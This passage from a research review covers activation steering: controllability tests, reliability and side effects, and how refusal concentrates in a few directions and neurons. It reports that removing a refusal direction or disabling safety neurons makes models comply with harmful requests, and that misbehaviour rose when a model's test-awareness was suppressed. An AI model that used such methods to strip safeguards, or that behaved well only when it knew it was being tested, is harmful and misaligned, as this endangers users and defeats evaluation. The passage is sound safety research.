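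More importantly, the guarantee applies only to predicted coverage, not to the model's actual behaviour. The coverage score assumes each candidate is applied at strength 1, but the final calculation changes the strengths and can reverse their signs. The real model may then respond differently from the linear approximation, and the coverage score ignores off-target change. Driver-OMP lacks even this limited guarantee, because theorems about orthogonal matching pursuit require columns that overlap little, and Zhang notes that a transformer's columns are typically redundant and highly correlated.

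### Four behaviours and six tests

Zhang describes the experiments as exploratory. They use small models and, for the main results, at most eight candidates. Each task pairs a source prompt with a target prompt, and the intervention has to make the source prompt produce the target prompt's readout.

- In the names task, GPT-2 small completes sentences like the one about Mary and John. The candidates are its 144 attention heads at each of four token positions.
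- In the multiple-choice task, Qwen3-4B answers questions from the humanities and from science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). The source prompt swaps the right option with a wrong one, but the readout still scores the original letter. If the swap moves the right answer from B to D, the intervention has to make the model favour B anyway.
- In the sentiment task, GPT-2 small continues short templates, and the readout compares the probabilities of eight positive and eight negative words.
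- In the refusal task, Qwen3-1.7B receives harmless and harmful instructions. The readout compares words that tend to open a refusal, such as "Sorry", with words that tend to open a helpful answer, such as "Sure".

Hitting a target once is weak evidence of control, so Zhang proposes six tests:

| Test | Question | Passing mark |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability | How close does a fixed dose come to the target? | Target error of at most 0.4 |
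| Signed reversal | Does the opposite push, on the target prompt, bring back the source behaviour? | Readout at least twice as far from the target as from the source |
| Dose response | Does a larger dose produce more change? | Rank correlation of at least 0.95 |
| Feedback controllability | Can someone hit several targets by adjusting only the dose? | Final error within 0.3, or 0.1 for refusal |
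| Off-target preservation | How much do other predictions change? | KL divergence of at most 0.001 |
| Held-out reuse | Does the intervention, or its set of sites, work on new prompts? | No common mark |

### Reaching the target with eight candidates

The simplest alternative to the two algorithms is Top-k, which ranks candidates by how well their predicted effects line up with q and takes the first k. It doesn't check whether they duplicate one another. Zhang also tried random sets and a slower method, nonlinear greedy, which shortlists up to 32 candidates at each step and tries each of them in the real model. The table gives the average target error:

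| Method | Names | Humanities | STEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver-OMP | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Coverage-Driver | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Top-k | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Random | 0.75 | 1.21 | 1.17 |
| Nonlinear greedy | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

All the methods that use information about the target did far better than random selection, which on average made the multiple-choice readouts worse than no intervention. Nonlinear greedy had the lowest error on all three tasks, so selection based on the linear approximation evidently misses better sets of sites of the same size. These are best-case results because Zhang fitted and tested each intervention on the same prompts. The multiple-choice columns also come from only eight questions per run and three runs per subject area.

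The evidence that the two new algorithms, Coverage-Driver and Driver-OMP, improve on Top-k is weak. Top-k did better than Coverage-Driver on names. On new prompts, the two were almost equal and Driver-OMP did worse than both. In a small test on Mistral-7B, which used a different error measure, Top-k had the lowest error at 0.008, while Driver-OMP, at 0.044, was hardly better than random selection at 0.050.

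### Paired and fixed directions

The low errors in the table also depend on where the directions came from. For each pair of prompts, Zhang took the activation on the target prompt minus the activation on the source prompt, so every pair had its own direction at each site. At a strength of 1, adding this paired direction simply replaces the source activation with the target activation:

h + (h′ − h) = h′

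The intervention copies part of the answer from a prompt that already produces it. The alternative is a fixed direction, the average difference over a set of training pairs. Only a fixed direction could steer a new prompt that has no paired prompt.

The next table compares the two kinds of direction by their target error on new prompts. In both cases, the sites and strengths come from training prompts.

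| Task | Coverage-Driver, paired | Top-k, paired | Coverage-Driver, fixed | Top-k, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| STEM | 0.17 | 0.17 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Refusal | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.78 |

Both methods met the 0.4 limit in all eight runs of the multiple-choice and sentiment tasks when they used paired directions, but in none when they used fixed directions, even with the limit loosened to 0.5.

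Feedback didn't make up for the missing information. In the multiple-choice runs, a controller started at a dose of zero, measured the average margin between the scored letter and the other three, and updated the dose up to twelve times:

new dose = old dose + 0.15 × (target − measured margin)

If the margin is 1 and the target is 3, the dose rises by 0.3. Because the dose accumulates past errors, this works like the integral term in an ordinary feedback controller. Each of the eight runs had six targets, making 48 in all:

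| Method | Humanities, paired | Humanities, fixed | STEM, paired | STEM, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver-OMP | 38 | 8 | 39 | 8 |
| Coverage-Driver | 46 | 8 | 47 | 7 |
| Top-k | 45 | 8 | 47 | 7 |

Without steering (a dose of zero), the model was already close enough to six of the humanities targets and three of the STEM targets to count as successes. Fixed directions therefore added only two successes in the humanities and four or five in STEM.

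A likely explanation is that averaging over questions cancels out the letters. One training question may need a shift from D to B, and another a shift from B to D. Their activation differences would point in roughly opposite directions, so their average would be close to zero.

Research on how models answer such questions fits this explanation. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) found that Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B answer in two stages. The models represent the chosen option after reading the last option, but represent its letter only later, close to where they give the answer. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) identified heads in the model Chinchilla that directly raise the score of the correct letter. Zhang's candidates in these runs were heads at the answer position, so their activations probably reflect particular letters more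 than a general idea of the right answer.

The dose-response test supports the same conclusion. With fixed directions on STEM questions, a larger dose steadily raised the margin in four of the eight runs and steadily lowered it in the other four. One would expect this split if averaging left only an accidental preference for some letters. The split also undermines the controller, which raises the dose when the margin is too low and so pushes the margin further from the target in half of the runs.

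*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports a more general version of this pattern, in which steering worked better when the activation differences for individual training pairs pointed in similar directions.

Sentiment pairs should agree more than multiple-choice pairs because they always go from negative to positive. On the sentiment task, fixed directions chosen by Coverage-Driver closed 94% of the average gap between source and target readouts on new prompts. The target error was still 0.75, because errors on individual prompts can cancel out in the average. For example, if two prompts each need a change of 2 and the intervention moves one by 3.5 and the other by 0.5, the average change is 2 but the target error is √(1.5² + 1.5²)/√8 = 0.75. The share of the gap closed also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 54 percentage points.

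Fixed directions failed the reversal test in every multiple-choice and sentiment run too. With paired directions, Coverage-Driver and Top-k passed in all of them.

### Reusable sites and reusable interventions

In a separate multiple-choice experiment, Zhang measured how well a set of sites transfers to new questions. The candidate sites were whole-layer activations (the residual stream, attention output or feed-forward output) in each of Qwen3-4B's 36 layers. One condition kept only the sites fixed and took the strengths and directions from the new questions. The other kept all three as they were after training. Recovery is the share of the average gap between source and target readouts that the intervention closes.

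| Method and condition | Humanities | STEM |
|---|---|---|
| Driver-OMP, same sites only | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Random sites, same sites only | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Driver-OMP, everything frozen | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Random sites also recovered about three quarters of the gap, which makes the 0.99 less impressive. A whole-layer activation copied from the target prompt carries a lot of information wherever it comes from, and refitting the strengths to the new targets helps further.

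The frozen condition fixes both the strengths and the directions, so fixing either one could have caused the drop to 0.02. The experiments with attention heads suggest that fixing the directions was the main cause, because strengths fitted in training worked well on new multiple-choice questions as long as the directions came from the new pairs.

The names task gives better evidence that particular sites matter. Zhang repeated the selection with five random samples and five budgets, from 3 to 16 candidates. Two heads, each at the last token, appeared in 15 of the 25 sets: head 9 in layer 9 and head 7 in layer 10. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, had already identified both by hand. Head 9 in layer 9 copies the name it attends to into the output, while head 7 in layer 10 lowers the score of the name it attends to.

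A site can be reusable when a direction isn't, possibly because the site keeps the same role while the useful direction changes with the prompt. An attention head that copies names, for example, has the same role in every sentence, but its output depends on whether the name is Mary or Anna.

Transfer was still far from complete. On new sentences, Top-k's sites scored 0.63 with refitted strengths and 0.43 with the original ones. Both scores use paired directions and a stricter measure that scores each prompt separately. Random sites scored below zero. Adding sites didn't always help. In another test, which started from head 9 in layer 9, adding a second site raised the average error from 0.59 to 0.70. Using seven sites reduced it to 0.35, but 29 of the 64 prompts still missed their targets by too much.

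Finding reusable sites is therefore easier than finding a reusable intervention. Using a paired direction requires write access to the model's activations and a second prompt that already produces the wanted readout. Someone who has that prompt may not need to steer the model at all. Success with paired directions is good evidence about where information passes through a model, but it doesn't give developers a ready-made control or attackers a ready-made exploit.

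### Refusal responded weakly

The pattern was different for refusal. Increasing the dose increased movement towards refusal in all 48 combinations of method, direction and run. But the target error at the normal dose stayed between 0.77 and 0.93, so no run met the limit of 0.4 or even a looser limit of 0.5. The interventions also failed the reversal test every time. An intervention can pass the dose-response test with almost no practical effect, because a perfect rank correlation requires only that each increase in dose moves the readout a little further.

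Feedback reached between 12 and 22 of 40 targets, but 10 of those needed no steering. Many of the misses were narrow. Raising the tolerance from 0.1 to 0.2 increases Coverage-Driver's total from 21 to 37, but 0.2 is generous because the targets spanned a range of only 0.4.

Paired and fixed directions worked about equally well here, so missing information about the pair can't be the main problem. The difference between harmful and harmless instructions is probably similar from one pair to the next, but the selected heads had too little influence on the readout. The candidates were single attention heads at one token position, so the result doesn't rule out stronger control through the residual stream, where other researchers have looked for a refusal direction.

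The readout is also a poor substitute for refusal, because it measures word probabilities before the model has written anything. Zhang did generate 320 continuations of harmful prompts, but each was only 16 tokens long. All of them began with a marker that opens the model's reasoning and none reached an answer, so the experiment can't show whether the interventions changed the model's final behaviour.

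### Off-target change

To measure side effects, Zhang applied the interventions to a separate set of 32 multiple-choice questions. The average KL divergence was 0.11 to 0.50 for the humanities interventions and 0.12 to 0.58 for the STEM ones, more than a hundred times the limit of 0.001. A few extreme cases raised the averages, but the medians were still about 0.05 to 0.06. Sentiment interventions averaged 0.006 to 0.012. None of these interventions met the limit in any run.

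The multiple-choice figures probably overstate the side effects. The test questions were of the same kind as the ones the interventions were meant to change, and each had its own paired direction, so some of the measured change is likely the intended effect showing up on other questions. This doesn't apply to sentiment, where a fixed direction for positive words changed answers to unrelated questions.

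Only the refusal interventions came close to the limit. Those from Driver-OMP averaged 0.0011 and met the limit in four of eight runs, while those from Coverage-Driver and Top-k averaged about 0.008 and never met it. But Driver-OMP also had the weakest effect on refusal. Steering a single head, as a comparison, changed other predictions by less than a millionth on average but reached only the targets that needed no steering.

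Zhang's formal method includes a penalty for off-target change and a separate limit on energy, but Zhang used neither when fitting the strengths in the multiple-choice and refusal runs, so little in the fitting discouraged side effects. The experiments therefore don't establish that any of the interventions meets all three conditions of the certificate.

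## Reliability and side effects of activation steering

Zhang's experiments were small, but researchers have run much larger tests of ordinary steering, usually with one fixed direction at one layer. They found that steering works well for some behaviours and prompts but badly for others, and that it often changes other behaviours unintentionally.

### Early optimism and a first check

Researchers showed in 2022 that they could extract steering vectors from a trained model. Over the next two years, others used such vectors to make models more truthful, change the topic or sentiment of a text, and increase or reduce refusal. This required some contrasting examples but no retraining. Rimsky and colleagues standardized the method as contrastive activation addition, which computes the vector as the difference between the model's average activations on two contrasting sets of examples. Most later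 reliability studies test this method or a close variant.

The early papers mostly reported average effects on a few behaviours. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) examined many more behaviours and looked at individual inputs. For each multiple-choice question, they subtracted the model's score for the unwanted answer from its score for the wanted one. Steerability is the slope of the line that best fits this difference plotted against the dose. If doses of 0, 1 and 2 give differences of −1, −0.4 and 0.2, the steerability is 0.6.

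Some behaviours were easy to steer and others hardly changed. Results also varied between prompts for the same behaviour, and on some inputs the steering vector pushed the model in the wrong direction. An average can hide these reversals. If six prompts move by 1 in the intended direction and four move by 0.5 in the opposite one, the average is still 0.4 in the intended direction. Part of the variation came from irrelevant cues that the vectors had picked up, such as which letter marked the wanted answer. Steerability also depended more on the dataset than on the model, which suggested that the training examples might be used to predict whether a vector would work.

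### Which training activations give a good vector

In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) tested this idea on six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used 38 multiple-choice datasets about personality traits, truthfulness and safety. They built the steering vector from half of each dataset and measured steerability on the other half.

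Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = ‖v‖² / (spread of positive activations + spread of negative activations)

Here v is the difference between the two averages, and the spread of a set is its variance summed over all dimensions. In the two-dimensional sentiment example, v = (4, 3), so ‖v‖² is 25. Each pair of sentences has a spread of 0.5, so the ratio is 25. If the sentences in each set were five times as far from their average, v would be the same but the ratio would be 1.

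They compared this ratio with three other measures. The table shows the range of correlations with steerability across the six models.

| Measure of the training activations | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69 to 0.82 |
| How closely individual pair differences point along v | 0.63 to 0.82 |
| How easily random projections separate the two sets | 0.47 to 0.76 |
| Number of dimensions in which the pair differences vary | 0.16 to 0.39 |

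*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* had already linked the second measure to success. The signal-to-noise ratio still had a correlation of 0.74 after the researchers removed differences between datasets, so it may also help in choosing a layer for a given behaviour.

An experiment to find out why the ratio works used artificial activations that mixed a known "true" direction with many irrelevant ones. The ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the estimated vector matched the true direction. It was only weakly related to the number of irrelevant directions active at once, and unrelated to how much the directions overlapped. Steering may therefore often fail because the vector is a poor estimate of the right direction, a problem that better examples could fix.

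But a high ratio doesn't guarantee that a vector represents the intended concept. In the artificial data, only the true direction differed systematically between the two sets. Real examples can differ in several ways, and a clean difference in the wrong concept would give just as high a ratio. The vectors for workplace values that mostly captured general compliance illustrate this problem. The study also measured only the scores of answer options, and Bhattarai and Alhanai point out that well-separated activations might strengthen steering but make free text less fluent.

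*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) proposes a different predictor, based on whether the steering direction points towards the desired output token. In a demonstration with refusal, it had a correlation of 0.945, which the paper presents as preliminary evidence. The predictor may miss cases like Liu's single neurons, which don't push directly towards the new behaviour.

### Predicting success from the first tokens

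Even a good steering vector must be applied at a suitable strength, which varies from prompt to prompt. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured this variation in *When is Your LLM Steerable?* by generating 1.4 million steered answers. They combined 150 concepts with 50 everyday prompts on three models of 1.7 to 3 billion parameters. For each combination, they tried 45 strengths of a difference-of-averages vector and 18 strengths of a vector taken from a linear classifier.

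Another language model labeled each answer as under-steered if it lacked the concept, over-steered if it no longer addressed the prompt coherently, or successful if it included the concept and still answered the prompt. Its labels agreed well with those of human annotators (Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers left out prompts that produced the concept without steering.

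Steering succeeded in only 11% to 23% of answers, depending on the model and method. These rates include many doses that were too low or too high, so they understate what a well-tuned dose can do. But the success rate across all concepts and prompts was also low at every individual dose. Some concepts had a wide range of effective doses, while others went from under-steered to over-steered after a very small increase in dose. Surface features such as emojis and capital letters were the hardest to steer, with success rates of 7% to 15%, compared with 13% to 30% for concepts such as asking a clarifying question or taking on a persona.

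Fan and colleagues then tried to predict the outcome early:

1. Generate the first six tokens with steering.
2. Run the same tokens through the model again without steering.
3. Compare the two sets of activations at several layers and token positions.
4. Give the comparisons to a classifier, which predicts one of the three outcomes.

For difference-of-averages vectors, the classifier had a macro-F1 score of about 0.8 on concepts from its training data and about 0.72 on 30 new ones. Macro-F1 weights the three outcomes equally, so a classifier can't score well by always predicting the most common one. The first two tokens supplied more than 75% of the useful information. The direction the activations moved was more informative than the distance.

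Activations can thus reveal an outcome before the text does. However, the classifier was much better at detecting failure than success. It caught 87% to 93% of over-steered answers but mistook 20% to 37% of successful ones for under-steered ones.

The classifier is still useful for finding a dose. Fan and colleagues used it to rank all the doses for each prompt, then generated full answers for up to 20 of them, stopping at the first success. This found a working dose almost as often (98%) as trying every dose, with about 11% as many generated tokens. But the procedure needs a judge to recognise success, which is easy for emojis but much harder for honesty.

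### Steering compared with prompting

A developer can also change a model's behavior simply by prompting it. *RealControlBench*, by Cai and colleagues, compares activation steering with prompting on three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. The tests cover following format constraints, using tools, solving mathematics problems, shortening the model's reasoning and judging whether an action is safe.

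For format constraints, they built each vector from 1,014 pairs of prompts that were identical except for an instruction such as "Answer in lowercase". They then applied the vector to new questions without such an instruction. For tool use, the model first had to decide whether to call a tool, ask for missing information or decline because no suitable tool was available. If it correctly asked or declined, it received the missing information or tool and then had to make the correct tool call.

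The results for Qwen3-8B were:

| Task | No steering | Prompting | Best steering method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a format constraint | 3.2% | 95.6% | 39.3% |
| First decision about a tool | 32.0% | 40.5% | 42.0% |
| First decision and follow-up call | 13.0% | 24.5% | 18.3% |
| Tool use over several turns | 8.3% | 9.5% | 10.5% |
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 81.4% | 79.3% | 84.3% |
| Judging whether an action is safe | 37.2% | 46.9% | 48.3% |

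The last column makes steering look better than any single method is, because it takes the best of five methods separately for each task, and no method was best on every task. On format constraints, prompting scored 90% to 96% across the three models, while the best steering methods scored 28% to 39%. No steering method ever satisfied the constraint to end every answer with the sentence "Hope this helps!" A fixed vector pushes every token in the same way, so it is probably a poor tool for an instruction that applies only at the end.

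The advantages of steering were small. In multi-turn tool use on Qwen, it beat prompting by about six of 600 conversations. On MATH500, the best method improved accuracy by 0.7 to 3.2 percentage points over no steering, but these gains did not reliably carry over to other mathematics tests. With one method, Llama-3.1-8B improved from 25% to 35% on problems from one competition but fell from 6.7% to 3.3% on those from another, a difference of one problem out of 30. The best steering result for judging safety, on Gemma-2-9B, was only 51% for a choice between "safe" and "unsafe".

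Steering also sometimes achieved its target but made the model worse at the task. One method shortened Llama's reasoning by 23%, but accuracy fell from 51% to 34%. Prompting shortened it by 30%, and accuracy fell only to 47%.

Prompting is therefore the better default for instructions that a model interprets correctly and follows. The comparison is less informative about cases where a model might misinterpret its instructions or fail to follow them, which is where developers would most want a tool that doesn't depend on instructions.

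### The trade-off between preference and utility

A steered answer can fail because it lacks the concept or because it is a bad answer. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, measure the two separately. For each question they take a matched pair of answers, one with the concept and one with its opposite, such as a favourable and an unfavourable restaurant review. If the model gives these answers probabilities P₊ and P₋, then

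preference = log(P₊ / P₋)

utility = log((P₊ + P₋) / (1 − P₊ − P₋))

Preference compares the two answers with each other. Utility compares both of them with everything else the model might write, including nonsense. Here is a made-up example:

| Steering | P₊ | P₋ | Preference | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 0.08 | −1.39 | −2.20 |
| Moderate | 0.08 | 0.02 | 1.39 | −2.20 |
| Strong | 0.009 | 0.001 | 2.20 | −4.60 |

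Moderate steering reverses the model's preference between the two answers without side effects. Strong steering increases the reversed preference further, but it also makes both answers much less likely because most of the probability moves to other text.

Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, which they steered towards power-seeking, psychopathic traits and ten miscellaneous concepts. Preference at first changed in proportion to steering strength, then levelled off. Utility was highest near zero strength and fell as the models were steered harder in either direction. Scaling small changes to the models' weights up and down produced similarly shaped curves, so the trade-off is not specific to steering.

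Their explanation is that natural activations occupy a limited region, and that later layers process activations outside it badly. They represent this with a decay factor that falls as the dose α moves away from some value α₀:

D(α) = (1 + (α − α₀)² / L)^(−p)

L and p set how quickly it falls, and all three constants can differ between positive and negative doses. The two curves are then

preference = (sα + r) D(α) + b

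utility = t D(α) + c

where s, r, b, t and c are further constants. The vector itself pushes preference up through sα, whereas utility changes only through the decay. These curves fitted the measurements closely, with R² above 0.95 in most cases.

The fit is weaker evidence for the explanation than it appears, because the preference curve has nine adjustable constants and many smooth curves would fit the data well. But the idea of a limited region is consistent with the collapse at high doses that Liu measured and the basins that Finlayson and colleagues described.

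The position of the trade-off depends on the vector. Xu and colleagues trained vectors with a method called SPLIT, which minimises

λ₊(−log P₊) + λ₋(−log P₋) + γ max(0, θ − preference)

The first two terms keep both answers likely, which protects utility. The last term penalises the vector until preference reaches a margin θ, and the other Greek letters set the balance between the terms. The next table compares SPLIT with simpler vectors. For each model, the first score is accuracy on the psychopathy test, and the second combines concept, instruction-following and fluency on a scale from 0 to 2.

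| Vector | Gemma, accuracy | Gemma, combined | Qwen, accuracy | Qwen, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0.50 | 50% | 0.47 |
| Difference of averages | 53% | 1.06 | 55% | 1.00 |
| Ordinary training | 97% | 1.45 | 97% | 1.58 |
| SPLIT | 99% | 1.65 | 98% | 1.65 |

The combined scores come from only 80 test prompts per model, so the gap between the last two rows is not very informative. The gap between trained vectors and the difference of averages is much larger. All of these interventions add one vector at one layer, so much of the evidence that steering is unreliable may apply only to low-compute methods of finding the vector. *RealControlBench* did not include vectors trained directly on the model's output, so it does not show how far they would close the gap with prompting.

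Xu and colleagues steered one fixed layer in each model, so their results don't show how the choice of layer affects the trade-off. In *Selective Steering*, Dang and Ngo (2026) found that text stayed coherent across eight models when they kept each activation's length constant and steered only at layers where the two sets of examples lay on opposite sides of zero. In the sentiment example, a dose of 1 moves the activation (−2, 1) to (2, 4), which doubles its length. Shrinking it back to its original length gives (1, 2), with a sentiment score of 2 instead of 4. The activation is still clearly positive but less extreme than the sentences that produced the vector.

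### Steering one behaviour and changing others

Steering can have side effects even when the model's text stays coherent. A steered model might hallucinate less but flatter its users more. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that first appeared in 2025 as *SteeringControl*, calls such links between behaviours entanglement. Siu, Crispino and colleagues used five methods to steer three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, aiming to change refusal, hallucination or bias. They measured the effects across 18 datasets, which also cover flattery and other social behaviours, reasoning, honesty, moral judgement and political views.

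For the behaviour they meant to change, they calculated how much of the possible improvement steering achieved:

effectiveness = (steered score − original score) / (1 − original score)

For everything else, they calculated the typical size of the change:

entanglement = √(average of (steered score − original score)²)

If steering raises a model's score for avoiding hallucinations from 60% to 80%, it achieves half of the possible improvement, so its effectiveness is 0.5. If scores on three other datasets change by 3, −4 and 0 percentage points, the entanglement is the root mean square of those changes, √(25/3), or about 2.9 points. Because the changes are squared, improvements count as entanglement too.

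Social behaviours and moral and political judgements changed most. Their average entanglement was above 10 points in Llama-3.1-8B and around 5 in the other two models. Reasoning stayed below 2, so a developer who tested only reasoning would have missed nearly all of these side effects. Some individual results were far worse than the averages, with falls of up to 76% in social behaviours. Steering against hallucination moved political answers up to 28% to the left in one case and 25% to the right in another.

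The intended effects were often weak. Steering against bias always achieved less than 20% of the possible improvement, partly because the models already scored well. Four of the five methods made Gemma-2-2B's hallucination worse on average. Steering was more effective at suppressing refusal than at reducing hallucination or bias. Siu and colleagues did not test strengthening refusal, because earlier work had found that it also makes models refuse harmless requests.

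These results come from settings that passed a side-effect check. The researchers discarded any combination of layer and dose that changed next-token predictions on ordinary instructions by an average KL divergence of more than 0.1. Zhang's reference limit is a hundred times stricter. Without the check, steering was more effective against refusal and hallucination, but entanglement often more than doubled.

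Conditional steering is more selective. It compares the prompt's activations with a reference vector and steers only if they are similar enough. For refusal, it was as effective as unchecked steering, with about as little entanglement as the checked version. It did not work well for bias, because the bias questions were too similar to ordinary ones and the system steered when it shouldn't have. In Llama, conditional steering against one kind of hallucination still made the model more biased and less likely to refuse harmful requests.

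Several groups have found that steering for an unrelated aim, or even in a random direction, can weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) correct steering vectors that cause this problem by learning one direction and removing it from the vector before use. They remove it with the same operation that removes a direction from an activation.

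An optimiser selects this direction to restore refusal of harmful requests. The corrected vector must keep nearly the same intended effect as the original and must not cause more refusals of harmless requests.

They tested the correction with vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness. The table shows the average attack success rate over seven scenarios.

| Model | No steering | Original vector | Corrected vector |
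|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 2.3% |

The correction also worked against three kinds of attack that were not used in the optimisation. On average, the corrected vectors kept 88% of the intended effect in the larger Qwen model and had a slightly stronger effect than the original vectors in the other two models. Refusals of borderline but harmless questions rose by at most about 4 percentage points. A simpler remedy, removing the standard refusal direction from the vector, helped much less.

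Li and Kasneci's results support a slightly weaker claim than their conclusion that the harmful part of a steering vector is largely separable from the useful part. In both Qwen models, the corrected vector made attacks less successful than they were without any steering, so the correction must add some protection as well as remove a harmful component. The two limits were also essential. Without them, in one Llama test, refusals of harmless requests rose by 50 percentage points and the intended effect disappeared. Still, the correction shows that at least this side effect of steering is avoidable.

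### How a laboratory has used steering

Anthropic has studied steering in its own models and in other developers' models. In 2025 work on persona vectors, its researchers found directions in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B for traits such as sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate. Subtracting a direction while the model was running reduced the trait, but stronger steering also lowered scores on a general knowledge test. This led the team to try steering during training instead.

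*The Assistant Axis* (2026) was also research on open-weight models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. It identified a direction that tracks how far a model has drifted from its usual role as a helpful assistant. Instead of pushing constantly along this direction, the researchers set a floor τ and intervened only when an activation fell below it:

if h·v < τ, then h ← h + (τ − h·v) v

where v has length 1. With a floor of 0 in the sentiment example, an activation that scores −1 would rise to 0, and one that scores 2.6 would stay as it was. The method reduced harmful answers to prompts that told the model to play a different character, with little effect on capability tests. Because it leaves normal activations alone, it avoids some of the side effects of a fixed dose.

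Anthropic has used steering to evaluate its own models. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it suppressed internal representations related to the model's awareness of being tested, to see whether the model behaved well only because it recognised the tests. Misbehaviour increased in some of the tests. Steering suits evaluation better than deployment because an evaluator can repeat a test at several steering strengths and discard incoherent answers, and no user receives the steered output. Goodfire's Ember offered steering to outside users, but the company deprecated it after little more than a year.

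## Concentration of refusal in a few directions and neurons

Siu and colleagues found that steering suppressed refusal more effectively than it reduced hallucination or bias. This may be because refusal depends on an unusually small part of the model. How much this matters for safety depends on who can access that part and whether there is a backup when it fails.

### One direction, or several that do the same job

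In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction in the residual stream mediates refusal in chat models. Adding it made models refuse harmless requests, and removing it made them answer harmful ones. The same direction was thus effective both to push on and to remove, whereas in the linear networks of control theory, the best nodes to push are different from the nodes whose loss does the most damage. People soon used the finding to remove refusal from open-weight models.

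Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, asked how many directions it takes to control refusal. They call a behaviour t-dimensional if control improves as directions are added up to t and hardly improves after that. Control means being able to both induce and suppress the behaviour, and only coherent answers count. For refusals that come from safety training, one direction was enough in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, and using two, three or five added little. More than one direction could fill this role, since all three methods of calculating it worked in Qwen and two worked in Llama.

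The same safety directions did not control every kind of refusal. When Wang and colleagues told the models to refuse every request, however harmless, removing those directions did little to stop the refusals. They then built directions specifically for this general kind of refusal, but even five at a time did not control it reliably. Removing them was ineffective in Llama, while in Qwen it changed the refusals but also damaged the text.

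Part of this difference may come from how the directions were built. The safety directions contrast harmful requests with harmless ones, while the general directions contrast finished refusals with finished answers. The general directions might therefore capture how a refusal reads more than what triggers it. The tests were also small, with 50 queries per condition and two models.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal, including hate speech, professional advice, questions too vague to answer and requests that exceed the model's abilities. In Gemma-2-9B, the directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. Yet in all three models they tested, steering along almost any of the 11 directions increased refusal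 by similar amounts. The choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal. One direction produced reminders that the model isn't human, another short expressions of confusion, and others moral or legal objections.

A small example shows how different directions can have the same effect. Suppose that the first of three coordinates decides whether the model refuses, and that the other two affect only the wording. Take these directions:

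v₁ = (1, 1, 0)

v₂ = (1, 0, 1)

The two vectors have a cosine similarity of only 0.5, but adding either one raises the first coordinate by exactly 1. The model refuses equally often with either vector but words its refusals differently.

Joad and colleagues found evidence for a structure like this with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that break an activation down into a few features from a long list. A small core of features was active across many categories of refusal, and a larger set was active in only one or a few. Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated refusals on safety grounds, but the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the requests that were vague, beyond their abilities or addressed to them as if they were human.

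The direction can vary by language too. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) compared the refusal directions for four languages with the English one. The Belarusian direction was closely aligned, but the Bashkir, Tajik and Yoruba directions diverged substantially. The Bashkir direction was almost perpendicular to the English one, with a cosine similarity of about −0.01. However, the comparison used the layer that worked best for English, and the refusal signal for Bashkir peaked in later layers, so some of the divergence comes from differences in where the model represents refusal.

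### How much a small share of neurons carries

Other researchers have looked for concentration in individual neurons. They call a neuron a safety neuron if the model's safety behaviour depends on it much more than its general ability does. Such claims need a control group, because disturbing enough neurons of any kind will change a model's behaviour.

An early study, *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024), tested whether a subset of neurons was enough to produce safe behaviour. It copied the activations of about 20,000 neurons from models with full safety training into versions that lacked the last stage of that training. This recovered more than 90% of the safety improvement. The same number of random neurons from the same layers did significantly worse. The 20,000 neurons made up 3% to 6% of each model's total, so this safety behaviour was concentrated, but not in just a handful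 of neurons.

*Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (Shi, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite test, switching the neurons off, in a Qwen model that accepts both images and text. The table gives the attack success rate, averaged over ten languages, for requests in which the harm came mainly from the image or mainly from the text, along with scores on two tests of general ability.

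| Neurons switched off | Attack success, image | Attack success, text | Multilingual mathematics | Image understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7% | 19.6% | 67.7 | 66.6 |
| Random, same layers | 26.1% | 20.7% | 69.2 | 65.3 |
| Safety neurons | 51.2% | 58.4% | 69.2 | 66.1 |

Disabling the safety neurons tripled the attack success rate for text and barely changed general ability, while disabling random neurons made little difference. This is good evidence that the model depends on these neurons in particular, but weaker evidence that no others could serve the same function. When Shi and colleagues trained only the safety neurons to improve safety, attack success fell to 6.2% for images and 5.5% for text. Training an equal number of random neurons worked nearly as well, reducing it to 7.7% and 7.3%.

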